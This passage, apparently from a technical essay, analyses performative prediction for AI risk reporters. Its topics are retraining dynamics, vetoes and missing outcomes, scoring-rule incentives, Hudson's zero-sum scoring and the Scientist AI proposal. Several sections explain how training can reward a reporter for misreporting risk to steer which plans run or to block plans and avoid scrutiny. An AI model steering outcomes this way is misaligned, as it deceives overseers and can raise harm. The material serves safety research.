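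The results also assume that a report affects only the outcome of its own plan and doesn't change which plans come up for review. But a safeguard may well protect other plans, for example if engineers respond to one warning by repairing a backup that many plans share. The repair then alters the outcomes of those other plans too, even if their own reports prompted no response.

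## Where does repeated retraining on these outcomes lead?

If the record suggests that a reporter overstates risk, the lab will probably retrain it on the newest outcomes. The new reports then change what the overseers do, which changes the next round of outcomes. Whether the reports converge depends on how sharply the overseers respond to them. If the reports converge, they match the observed risk, which can be well below the baseline risk.

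### Stable and optimal reporters

The standard framework comes from a paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), *Performative Prediction*, which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review in their later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Let θ be the reporter's parameters and z a plan together with its outcome. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of plans and outcomes that the lab would see with that reporter in use. With ℓ(z; θ) as the loss, the *performative risk* is

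PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

"Risk" here means average prediction loss, not the probability of harm. A reporter is *performatively optimal* if no other reporter has a lower PR. It is *performatively stable* if no other reporter fits the data from D(θ) better. Repeated retraining fits each new reporter to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

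Retraining leaves a stable reporter unchanged, so a lab can test for stability with the data it already has. Testing for optimality is much harder. It requires comparing the reporter with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it.

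### Two ways to respond to a warning

The 160 plans that have only the hidden flaw have a baseline risk of 25%, which a safeguard cuts to 5%. The first reporter trains on outcomes from before anyone acted on reports, so it correctly reports 25%.

Suppose the overseers add the safeguard whenever the report exceeds 20%. After a report of 25%, all 160 plans get the safeguard, harm follows 5% of them, and the retrained reporter reports 5%. The overseers then drop the safeguard, harm returns to 25%, and the next reporter reports 25% again. The reports alternate forever, and each is wrong about the round in which the overseers use it. The plans cause 8 harms in one round and 40 in the next, an average of 24. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting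 0, and no stable prediction exists.

Training on all past rounds together doesn't solve this. The reports would hover around 20% and exceed the limit in about one round in four, so harms would average 32 a round. The reports would be steadier, but more harm would occur than when they swing between extremes.

Now suppose each overseer has her own limit, and the limits are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. A report of p then leads overseers to add safeguards to a share 2.5p of the flawed plans. Each safeguard removes 20 percentage points of risk, so the observed risk is 0.25 − 0.5p. If the first report is 25%, repeated retraining produces reports of 12.5%, 18.75%, 15.6% and 17.2%, which eventually settle at 16.7%, where 0.25 − 0.5p equals p.

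The overseers respond more sharply when the limits are closer together. The table includes two sharper responses. In one, every flawed plan gets safeguards when the report reaches 25%, and in the other, when it reaches 16.7%.

| Reporter | One limit at 20% | Limits from 0% to 40% | Limits from 0% to 25% | Limits from 0% to 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2nd | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
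| 3rd | 25% | 18.75% | 21% | 19% |
| 4th | 5% | 15.6% | 8.2% | 5% |
| 5th | 25% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 19% |
| Eventually | Alternates | 16.7% | 13.9% | Alternates |

In the last column, a self-consistent report exists at about 11.4%, but full retraining never reaches it. If the lab instead moved the report only halfway towards the newest harm rate each time, it would reach that value, with successive reports of 25%, 15%, 11% and 11.4%. This is a simple case of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call repeated gradient descent, which takes one small training step per round instead of refitting the model completely.

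*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) finds the same two patterns in medical risk scores. It assumes that higher scores lead to stronger interventions, that interventions reduce risk, and that each new score perfectly fits the latest outcomes. A patient's new score is then a decreasing function of the old one, and exactly one value stays the same after retraining. If the function's slope at that value is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two other values unless they start at the unchanging one. If interventions respond weakly enough to the score, the scores converge, alternating above and below their limit as they approach it.

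Self-fulfilling warnings, by contrast, can push the reported risk steadily upward. Suppose a plan has a baseline risk of 10%, but a warning leads managers to withdraw some of its supervision, so the observed risk is 0.10 + 0.5p, where p is the reported risk. With repeated retraining, the reports climb from 10% to 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, approaching a stable value of 20%. At that point, the warnings have doubled the risk of harm.

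### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

The constant ε, the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, limits how much the data distribution can change when the parameters change by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures that change as the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single group of plans with yes-or-no outcomes, this distance is the difference between the two harm rates.

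The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is a lower bound on the loss's upward curvature. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from its minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best fit far.

Under these limits, if two reporters differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fit moves by at most εβd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

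For the flawed plans, let the only parameter be the report r, and let the loss be (y − r)², where y is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Then β = γ = 2. With limits spread from 0% to 40%, a one-point rise in the report lowers the harm rate by half a point, so ε = 0.5 and each retraining halves the remaining error. Of the other two gradual responses, the theorem covers the one with ε = 0.8 but not the one with ε = 1.2. With a single limit at 20%, the harm rate jumps by 20 points at the limit, so no finite ε exists.

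The theorem gives no guarantee if any of its conditions fails. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show this for the strong convexity condition with the loss βyθ, where θ ranges from −1 to 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is always at one end of the range, and a tiny change in y can move it to the other end. Retraining makes θ jump between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

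There is also a proof for limited data. When the lab fully refits the model each time, ε must be less than half the previous limit, and the proof guarantees only that the parameters get close to the stable point and stay close. The number of cases needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features. For a latent state with thousands of numbers, the guarantee would be useless in practice, although real training may need far less data. In the example, if each round had only 160 flawed plans, chance alone would keep the reports moving by about three percentage points around 16.7%.

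### Accurate only while people act on it

At the stable report of 16.7%, about 42% of the flawed plans get a safeguard, and harm follows 16.7% of all the flawed plans. The report is accurate and stays accurate if the lab retrains. But a new team that reads it as the risk of running the plans without safeguards will expect 27 harms when the true number is 40. If the team requires safeguards only for plans with a reported risk above 20%, it will drop them from every flawed plan.

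Liley and colleagues illustrate this with flu vaccination. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, the measured risk of flu falls, and a new assessment based on the lower figure suggests that people no longer need the vaccine. In another example, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. A new score, fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, then underestimates the drug's danger.

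*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) calls retraining that accounts for this bias "repeated risk minimisation" and retraining that ignores it "naïve updating". The retraining procedure can be identical in both cases, which differ in whether people understand what the new score measures.

Liley and colleagues also show that a better-fitting method can produce a score that performs worse in use, because its predictions prompt different interventions. An organisation comparing the two scores in use might therefore keep the one from the method that fits less well.

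### A stable reporter can be far from the best one

Stability doesn't imply a low loss, let alone little harm. In the example with limits from 0% to 40%, the performative risk under squared loss is

PR(r) = 0.25 − r + 2r²

for reports up to 40%. It is lowest at r = 25%, where it is 0.125, compared with 0.139 at the stable report of 16.7%. The higher report also leads to fewer harms, 20 instead of 27. It is a poorer description of what happens, since harm follows only 12.5% of the plans, but outcomes are easier to predict when fewer plans go wrong.

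The optimal report equals the baseline risk here only by coincidence. If the baseline risk were 10% and a report of r led to an observed risk of 0.10 − 0.5r, the optimal report would be 17.5%, even though only about 1% of the plans would lead to harm. Training a reporter to give the optimal report can therefore reward it for changing outcomes as well as predicting them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the example with a 25% baseline, L = 1, so the bound is 50 percentage points, while the actual gap is about 8.

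*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable point has the highest possible performative risk. In one version, θ ranges from −10 to 10, the data point z always equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Here β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, so retraining must converge. The best fit to any z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, taking it from 10 to 7.5, then 5.6, and eventually towards 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so it rises from −25 to −14.1, then −7.9, and approaches its maximum of 0. Each retraining lowers the loss on the data already collected, but the new model's loss is higher than its predecessor's once it is in use and the data have shifted in response.

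This example is artificial, and Miller and colleagues also describe conditions under which the performative risk is convex, which makes the optimum easier to find. But the example shows that a lab can't infer from convergence that its reporter is good. A further problem for harm reporters is that neither the point retraining converges to nor the optimum is defined by the number of harms. Liley and colleagues instead define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes for a fixed total cost of intervention, and show that naïve updating doesn't generally achieve it.

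### Adding vetoes to the loop

So far, every flawed plan has run, with or without a safeguard. Suppose instead that the lab vetoes any plan with a report above 20%. Overseers add safeguards to the rest as before, with limits from 0% to 40%.

If the first report is 25%, the lab vetoes every flawed plan. No new outcomes arrive, so retraining leaves the report at 25%. If the first report is 15%, the plans run and the reports move through 17.5% and 16.25% towards 16.7%, always below the limit. Whether the lab blocks the plans forever or runs them forever depends only on the first report. If the lab had outcomes for every plan, retraining would reach 16.7% from either start, so the missing labels have created the second resting point at 25%.

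Valdrighi and colleagues study this combination of missing and altered outcomes. They had already shown that retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far as possible from the right one, even when predictions don't affect outcomes. Their remedy, *robust repeated risk minimisation*, uses the ordinary loss for cases with outcomes and a worst-case loss for cases without them.

Take a vetoed plan, and let ℓ₀ be the loss if it would have been harmless and ℓ₁ the loss if it would have caused harm. If its probability of harm is α, its expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ, where Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. The lab doesn't know α, but suppose it knows that α lies between l and u. The expected loss is a straight line in α, so its highest value is at one of those ends. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function that is always slightly larger:

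ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

This keeps the loss strongly convex but may lose the smoothness that the convergence theorem requires, because l and u can jump between similar cases.

In the thousand-plan example, the lab knows nothing about the plans with a warning sign, so l = 0 and u = 1, and a report of 50% minimises the worst-case loss for each of them. The small reporter from earlier has a parameter c for the sign, which the labelled plans left undetermined. If the other parameters keep the values that fit the labelled plans, minimising the worst-case loss sets c to about 3.9. The reporter then estimates a risk of 39% for plans with only the sign, where the true figure is 30%, and 94% for plans with both the sign and the flaw, where the true figure is 60%. These estimates are poor, but both kinds of plan stay blocked. With c = 0, 160 of these plans would run.

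The method doesn't help with the flawed plans whose reported risk started at 25%. With no limits on their risk, the worst-case loss raises the reported risk to 50%, so the lab keeps blocking them.

### How far can robust retraining stray?

Valdrighi and colleagues first limit the error from a single retraining. For a reporter that passes a weighted sum of features through the logistic function and trains on log loss, the robust update differs from the update with every label by at most

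(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where R is the largest length of a feature vector and O is 1 for cases with outcomes. The expectation is the share of cases without outcomes times the average width of their intervals. With 200 of 1,000 plans vetoed and no knowledge of their risk, it is 0.2. If the lab could narrow each interval to 40 percentage points, it would be 0.08.

These errors carry over from round to round. Let κ be the largest possible error in one round, and let η = εβ/γ. If η is below 1, retraining with every label would shrink the distance to the stable point by a factor of η or better, so the robust version leaves a distance of at most η times the old one plus κ. Over many rounds, the distance can't stay above

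κ/(1 − η).

This is twice the error from one round if η = 0.5 and ten times if η = 0.9, so missing outcomes add more error when people respond strongly to predictions. The bound shows that robust retraining stays in this region around the stable point, but not that it converges.

Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the intervals by assuming that the probability of a positive label changes by at most Lₓ per unit of distance between cases. If accepted cases of one kind have a 30% chance of a positive label and Lₓ = 0.15, a refused case one unit away must have a chance between 15% and 45%. Each new round can narrow this range by adding accepted cases closer to the refused ones. If the model also changes outcomes directly, evidence from earlier rounds counts for less, because a different model influenced those outcomes.

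### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, repeated with ten random seeds. They based the starting credit scores and repayment rates on US credit data. After the model's decision, scores rise for applicants with more than a 50% chance of repaying and fall for the others. The change is larger when the model predicts repayment more confidently. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50% and is penalized for scoring two racial groups differently.

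| Method | Labels used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | All | Defines the stable point |
| Robust retraining | Accepted cases, with a worst-case loss for the rest | Closest to the stable point, at a distance of 0.212 |
| Accept-only | Accepted cases | Among the two farthest |
| Affine risk minimisation | Accepted cases from the last three rounds | Farther than robust retraining |
| DCEM | Accepted cases, with the model's own predictions filled in for the rest | Farther than robust retraining |
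| Doubly robust estimator | Accepted cases, with corrected estimates for all | Diverged |

The distance of 0.212 (standard deviation 0.025) is between parameter vectors, so it has no direct meaning for loans. The model's loss was close to the oracle's. The average interval for refused applicants quickly narrowed to about 10 percentage points and ended at roughly 16% to 24%. The increase in loss when a new model went into use fell below 0.0001, which suggests the method settled even though no theorem guarantees it.

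The doubly robust estimator predicts every applicant's outcome from accepted cases, then corrects the prediction by dividing by the chance of acceptance. Under a fixed threshold, refused applicants have zero chance of acceptance. The researchers used the predicted chance of repayment instead, and they suggest the method diverged because its assumptions fail under a threshold.

The simulation seems to lie well outside the conditions of the convergence theorem. The penalty on large parameters guarantees a γ of at most about 0.02, and β is at least 1 because every applicant has a constant feature equal to 1. The sensitivity would therefore have to be below 0.02, but changing the model's constant term by one unit can move the average credit score by much more than that. The results are encouraging evidence for the method, but they don't test the theorem's bound under the conditions it assumes.

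The main experiment also gave the method the correct Lₓ of 0.15, which a real lender wouldn't know. With a fixed threshold, Lₓ can't be learned from accepted cases alone, because two populations can look identical among accepted applicants and differ completely among the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues tried an estimate of 0.287, based on 2,000 simulated applicants accepted at random. The model's distance from the stable point rose to 0.363, still smaller than for the competing methods, and the loss rose by only 0.001. Setting Lₓ 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, because the intervals were narrower. But if Lₓ is too low, the true chance may fall outside the interval, and the guarantee no longer holds.

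### From lenders to harm reporters

The sequences in the table occur in any field, not just lending or medicine, when people respond to a report as described and the lab fits the next report to the latest outcomes. A lab could find out which pattern to expect by recording how often overseers add safeguards at different reported risks. A company rule that requires safeguards above a single risk limit would produce the worst pattern, because all overseers would start or stop adding them at the same reported risk.

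Whether the guarantees carry over is much less certain, partly because the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its parameters. Lₓ would also be harder to choose than in lending, where an expert can judge how much repayment changes between similar credit scores. Two plans that differ only in which database they delete might have almost the same latent state but very different risks. A safe value of Lₓ would then be so large that the intervals would be useless.

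The experiment most relevant to a harm reporter is in an appendix by Valdrighi and colleagues, where the model changes the chance of repayment itself. Robust retraining again came closest to the stable point. But the model's effect on repayment was the same for every applicant and depended on how much weight the model gave to credit scores. A warning mainly affects the plan it is about, and neither experiment tests that kind of effect.

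The planner may also make the distribution map more sensitive. A planner that searches for plans the reporter will pass could choose very different plans after a small change in the reporter, which would make ε large. This is a conjecture, and none of these papers includes a planner.

The framework also assumes that the same reporter always produces the same data, whatever reporters came before it, but overseers remember earlier reports. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work on models whose effects change as people lose trust in them after inaccurate predictions. If overseers saw reports alternate between 25% and 5%, they might well stop acting on them. The observed risk would then return to 25%, and retraining would settle on reporting 25%, which would be correct, but overseers would ignore it.

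## Can training reward a reporter for steering the outcome?

Training can reward a reporter for steering the outcome if it gives the reporter credit for the effects of its own reports. Repeated retraining doesn't give this credit, because the lab fits each new reporter to outcomes that have already happened, which its reports can't change. But a lab could put a reporter into use, measure how well its reports match what happens next, and adjust it to improve that match. This favours reports that make outcomes easier to predict, and such reports can either reduce harm or increase it. The reporter doesn't need a goal for this to happen, since training keeps whatever parameters lower the loss.

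### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes that harm has probability q expects a better score from reporting q than from any other report. Log loss and squared loss, for which lower is better, are both strictly proper.

If the report is r and the probability of harm is q, the expected squared loss is

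q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the inaccuracy of the report. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. If the report has no effect on q, the second term is fixed and only reporting q minimises the loss. But a report that pushes q towards 0 or 1 lowers the second term, and this reduction can outweigh some inaccuracy in the first.

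Other strictly proper rules have the same problem. Under each, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of q, meaning that its graph curves upwards. So for any q strictly between 0 and 1, an honest forecaster would have a better expected score at some other probability.

### When the honest report scores worse

Let f(r) be the risk observed after a report of r. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a report honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that f(r) = r. They proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability r* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f for which r* is the only honest report but another report scores better.

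The proof starts from a world in which every report comes true, so f(r) = r. All reports are honest there, and at least one of them scores better than r*. Now pull every outcome slightly towards r*:

f(r) = (1 − α)r + αr*.

For any α above zero, r* is the only honest report. But if α is small enough, the better-scoring report is still almost accurate and keeps most of its advantage.

With r* = 50% and α = 0.2, the observed risk is 0.1 + 0.8r. This could happen if managers assign their best engineers to plans with low reported risk and withdraw them from plans with high reported risk. The table shows the results for 100 such plans.

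| Report | Observed risk | Harms in 100 plans | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The loss is 0.1 + 0.6r(1 − r), so the honest report, 50%, has the highest loss. Reports of 0% and 100% have the same loss, although the first leads to 10 harms and the second to 90. If training lowers this loss in small steps, a reporter that starts just below 50% will drift to 0%, and one that starts just above will drift to 100%.

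When warnings are self-defeating, training can reward exaggeration. For the flawed plans, a report of 25% had a lower loss than the honest report of 16.7%. The higher report is wrong by 12.5 percentage points, which adds 0.016 to the loss, but the extra safeguards it prompts reduce the loss due to unpredictability from 0.139 to 0.109.

In that case exaggeration prevents harm, but the incentive reverses when the risk is above 50%. Suppose a plan has a baseline risk of 90%, and a report of r lowers it to 0.9 − 0.5r. The honest report is 60%, but a report of 57.5% has a slightly lower loss because it leads to fewer safeguards and raises the observed risk to 61.25%. The difference is small here, but training on this loss rewards a reporter for understating the risk of very dangerous plans.

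When the best-scoring report under squared loss lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error has a simple formula:

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½),

where f′(r) is the change in observed risk per unit of change in the report. The error is therefore largest when people respond strongly and the report is far from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that if nature draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. (This is the straight-line distance between two lists of five probabilities.) Real responses may be much weaker or stronger than these random ones.

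When there are only two outcomes, such as harm and no harm, a lab that knows a limit on how strongly people respond to reports can choose a strictly proper scoring rule that keeps the error of the best-scoring report below any level it likes. But the penalties must then vary enormously. The penalty for misreporting by a few points might be thousands of times larger near 67% than near 50%, and a model trained this way may learn to predict well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response within the limit.

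These special rules also favour some honest reports over others when there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. Under squared loss, 10% and 90% both have a loss of 0.09. The special rules would favour either the lowest or the highest honest report, depending on their design, but accuracy doesn't determine which is better for the bank.

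### Reports that decide which plan runs

A report can also change the outcome by changing which plan the overseers choose. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Adapted to harm, the example has a plan A with a 50% risk and a plan B with a 75% risk, and the overseers run whichever plan has the lower reported risk. If the reporter is honest, the overseers run A and the expected log loss is 0.69. If it reports 80% for A and 75% for B, the overseers run B and the expected log loss is 0.56. The false report lowers the loss because B's outcome is easier to predict, even though B is more dangerous.

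Training rewards the false report only if the report influences which plan the overseers choose and the rejected plan's outcome is never observed. Plan A never runs, so no outcome label contradicts the report of 80%. The false report would increase the loss if the overseers ran both plans, and it would gain the reporter nothing if they ignored the reports when choosing.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee an honest report about the best option. Hudson notes that rewarding the forecaster for good outcomes can avoid the problem, but the decision-maker then has to specify how good each outcome is.

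Vetoes create a similar incentive. Suppose the overseers veto any plan with a reported risk above 20%, and a plan has a true risk of 10%. An honest report lets the plan run, with an expected squared loss of 0.09. A report of 25% blocks it, so there is no outcome and no loss. If the lab trains the reporter to minimise its total loss over recorded outcomes, blocking every plan gives a perfect score. Averaging the loss over executed plans doesn't remove the incentive, because the reporter can still lower its average loss by blocking all but the most predictable plans.

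### Why every option needs a chance

Yiling Chen and Ian Kash described the general problem in 2011. In their setup, according to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), an expert forecasts the outcome of every available action, and a decision rule announced in advance turns those forecasts into a probability of taking each action. Only the chosen action's outcome is observed. A score is proper for that decision rule if the expert can't expect to score higher by misreporting.

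Chen, Kash and two co-authors showed that honest reporting becomes possible if every action has some chance of being chosen. Let πᵢ be the chance that plan i runs and ℓᵢ the expected loss of the report about it. If the lab divides each observed loss by the chance that the plan would run, the expected total is

Σ πᵢ × (ℓᵢ / πᵢ) = Σ ℓᵢ.

The chances of each option being chosen cancel out, so a reporter can't improve its score by changing them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) obtains the same result for markets in which traders bet on the consequences of each possible decision. Traders don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

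The next table applies this to plans A and B. The overseers now run the plan with the lower reported risk 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time.

| Reported risks of A and B | Log loss if the lower report always wins | Log loss with 90/10 choice, unweighted | Log loss with 90/10 choice, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% (honest) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.26 |
| 80% and 75% (A overstated) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.48 |

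The weights remove the incentive in this example because they multiply A's loss by ten on the rare occasions when A runs. Random choice without the weights wouldn't remove it.

Every plan must have some chance of running, which is the positivity condition again. The same weights that correct for selective labels also stop the reporter from gaining by influencing which plan runs. If any plan has no chance of running, both corrections fail.

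The cancellation also assumes that each plan's risk stays the same regardless of the report. If the lab adds a safeguard in response to a high report, it has to treat "run A" and "run A with a safeguard" as separate options, each with its own report and its own chance of harm. Hudson makes the same point with a professor choosing lunch. Forecasts that cover only restaurants may still influence which dish the professor orders.

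Choosing plans at random may be impractical when some are dangerous, because even a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of running would sometimes run. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that tiny probabilities require huge amounts of training data.

### Making reporters compete

Hudson's alternative uses at least two reporters. Each reporter's relative score is its ordinary score minus the average ordinary score of its competitors, so the relative scores always sum to zero. Steering the overseers towards a predictable plan no longer helps a reporter, because that plan is easier for every reporter to predict.

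Suppose two reporters both put the risk of harm at 80% for plan A and 75% for plan B. The overseers take the lowest risk reported for each plan and run the plan with the lower figure. They run B, and both reporters score zero. If one reporter instead gives the true risk for A, 50%, the overseers run A. The honest reporter's expected log loss is then 0.69 and its competitor's is 0.92, so the shared misreport is unstable because either reporter can gain an advantage of about 0.22 by reporting A's risk honestly.

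Hudson proves that under this arrangement, the overseers run the plan they would choose if they knew the truth, and all reports about that plan are accurate. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no reporter can gain by changing only its own reports. He also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result. Reports about the other plans may still be somewhat wrong, because those plans aren't run and so have no outcomes. If the overseers choose partly at random among acceptable plans, those reports become honest too, and the overseers never run a plan they would refuse if they knew its risk.

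The proofs assume that all the reporters have access to the true probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for reporters trained on selective labels. In the thousand-plan example, two reporters trained on the same record would both lack evidence about the warning sign, and might both report 1.25% for plans whose true risk is 30%. Competition removes a reason for the reporters to misreport their estimates, but it doesn't add the missing outcomes to the record.

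Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose actions with higher predicted value. Hudson designed the training to count the effect of predictions on that choice. With ordinary scoring, the model kept getting better at predicting the outcomes of chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The value of the decisions levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all actions and the value of the decisions kept improving.

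In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training and ordinary training that no longer counted the prediction's effect on the decision-maker's choice both reduced the steering. Zero-sum training worked faster and further than ordinary training when it compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, perhaps because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. When the two predictions were identical, it worked about as well as ordinary training. These results show that the mechanism can work when the lab can simulate every outcome, which is much easier than training on the outcomes of real plans.

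### Which training methods create the incentive?

Two training methods can use the same outcomes and still push a reporter in opposite directions. For the plans with an observed risk of f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r, an ordinary training step treats the recorded outcome y as fixed, so the slope of the squared loss with respect to the report is 2(r − y), which averages 2(r − f(r)). Small steps against this slope move the report towards the honest 50%. Reinforcement learning tries different reports in deployment and makes those that score well more likely. On average, it moves down the slope of the expected loss, which includes the report's effect on the outcome, and this takes the report away from 50%.

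Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the prediction. Repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both do this, and when they converge in this setting, they reach honest reports. If there are several honest reports, the starting point rather than the score determines which one they reach.

A lab can bring back the incentive to steer by choosing between finished reporters. Suppose it trains two reporters on fixed records, and one gives 50% for these plans while the other gives 95%. In use, their losses are 0.25 and about 0.13, so a lab that keeps whichever looks more accurate will choose the second. Harms per 100 plans then rise from 50 to 86, although training rewarded neither reporter for steering. Hudson also mentions economic competition as a form of selection that could favour predictors that influence outcomes.

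Training on fixed records could also lead a model to steer outcomes, but less directly. The model might learn to search for the report with the best expected score instead of simply estimating the risk. Both procedures give the same answers on records that the model's reports couldn't affect, so they have the same training loss. They would give different answers in use, when the model's reports can affect outcomes. Hudson lists this as one way that a model trained only on historical data could become manipulative, but his experiments don't test how likely it is.

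### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for a predictor without this incentive is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a *Predictor* that estimates the probabilities of statements from a fixed set of data. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, selects which of its answers to release. As a guardrail, the Predictor can also estimate how much an action would increase the chance of a specified harm, so that the scaffold can block the action. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio suggested using such predictors to improve the monitors that companies already place around AI agents.

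Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the lab may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause or are likely to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on later events and choosing between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after deployment. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. It treats a released report as an intervention and estimates f(r), the risk if the scaffold releases report r.

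Formally, the requirement is that training must behave the same way if someone swaps futures that the Predictor's starting assumptions treat as interchangeable. In one example, a point moves left or right at random, and the Predictor's answers influence its direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't guide the point towards a target on the right from every position, because it would have to pull equally towards the mirror-image target on the left. It could still guide the point to the centre, because swapping left and right leaves the centre unchanged. How much this protects a harm reporter therefore depends on how many such symmetries involve harm, which the paper doesn't analyse.

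Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training favours some over others, and C limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because no training signal favours Predictors that cause harm. The bound is only as strong as these two arguments. For C in particular, consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small value but doesn't guarantee one, since dangerous Predictors might happen to share features that training favours for other reasons. The requirement is also hard to check from a model's behaviour, as the paper acknowledges. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly places Scientist AI within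 a wider system that includes independent verification and other controls.

The bound doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, so the problem of missing outcomes remains. A Predictor that approximates the Bayesian answer well should at least be uncertain about plans with the warning sign, because the record doesn't determine their risk. But its estimate for them would depend heavily on its starting assumptions.

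Altered outcomes can also affect training between runs, because Bengio and colleagues allow the lab to add observed consequences to the data for a later Predictor. No single run then rewards steering, but the sequence of runs resembles repeated retraining. If every flawed plan received the same report and the same response, a later Predictor can't recover the baseline risk from the record alone.

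### Choosing between self-consistent answers

Even an honest predictor may be able to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies, meaning reports that would each come true if made. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, acknowledges that a purely predictive AI might in effect have this choice. Bengio and colleagues now give the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One rule is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm. In the bank example, the scaffold would choose the forecast of a 10% chance of a run.

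If no report would come true, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. This can lead to more harm when overseers add safeguards only above a fixed limit. In the earlier example, flawed plans have a 25% risk after a report of 20% or less and a 5% risk after a higher report. A report of 20% misses by 5 percentage points, while one just above 20% misses by about 15. The scaffold therefore releases the 20% report, which prompts no safeguards and leads to 40 harms in 160 plans instead of 8. A rule that minimised predicted harm would choose a higher report, but that means deliberately choosing reports for their effects. According to the paper, people can inspect this choice when it is written in the scaffold, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in the Predictor.

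Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that a capable system could learn to steer the outcome through any freedom it has to choose among self-consistent answers. He proposes reporting a range selected by a fixed mathematical rule. The range must remain correct even if the reader acts on only part of it, and the rule selects the smallest range that can be built up from the risk when the predictor gives no answer.

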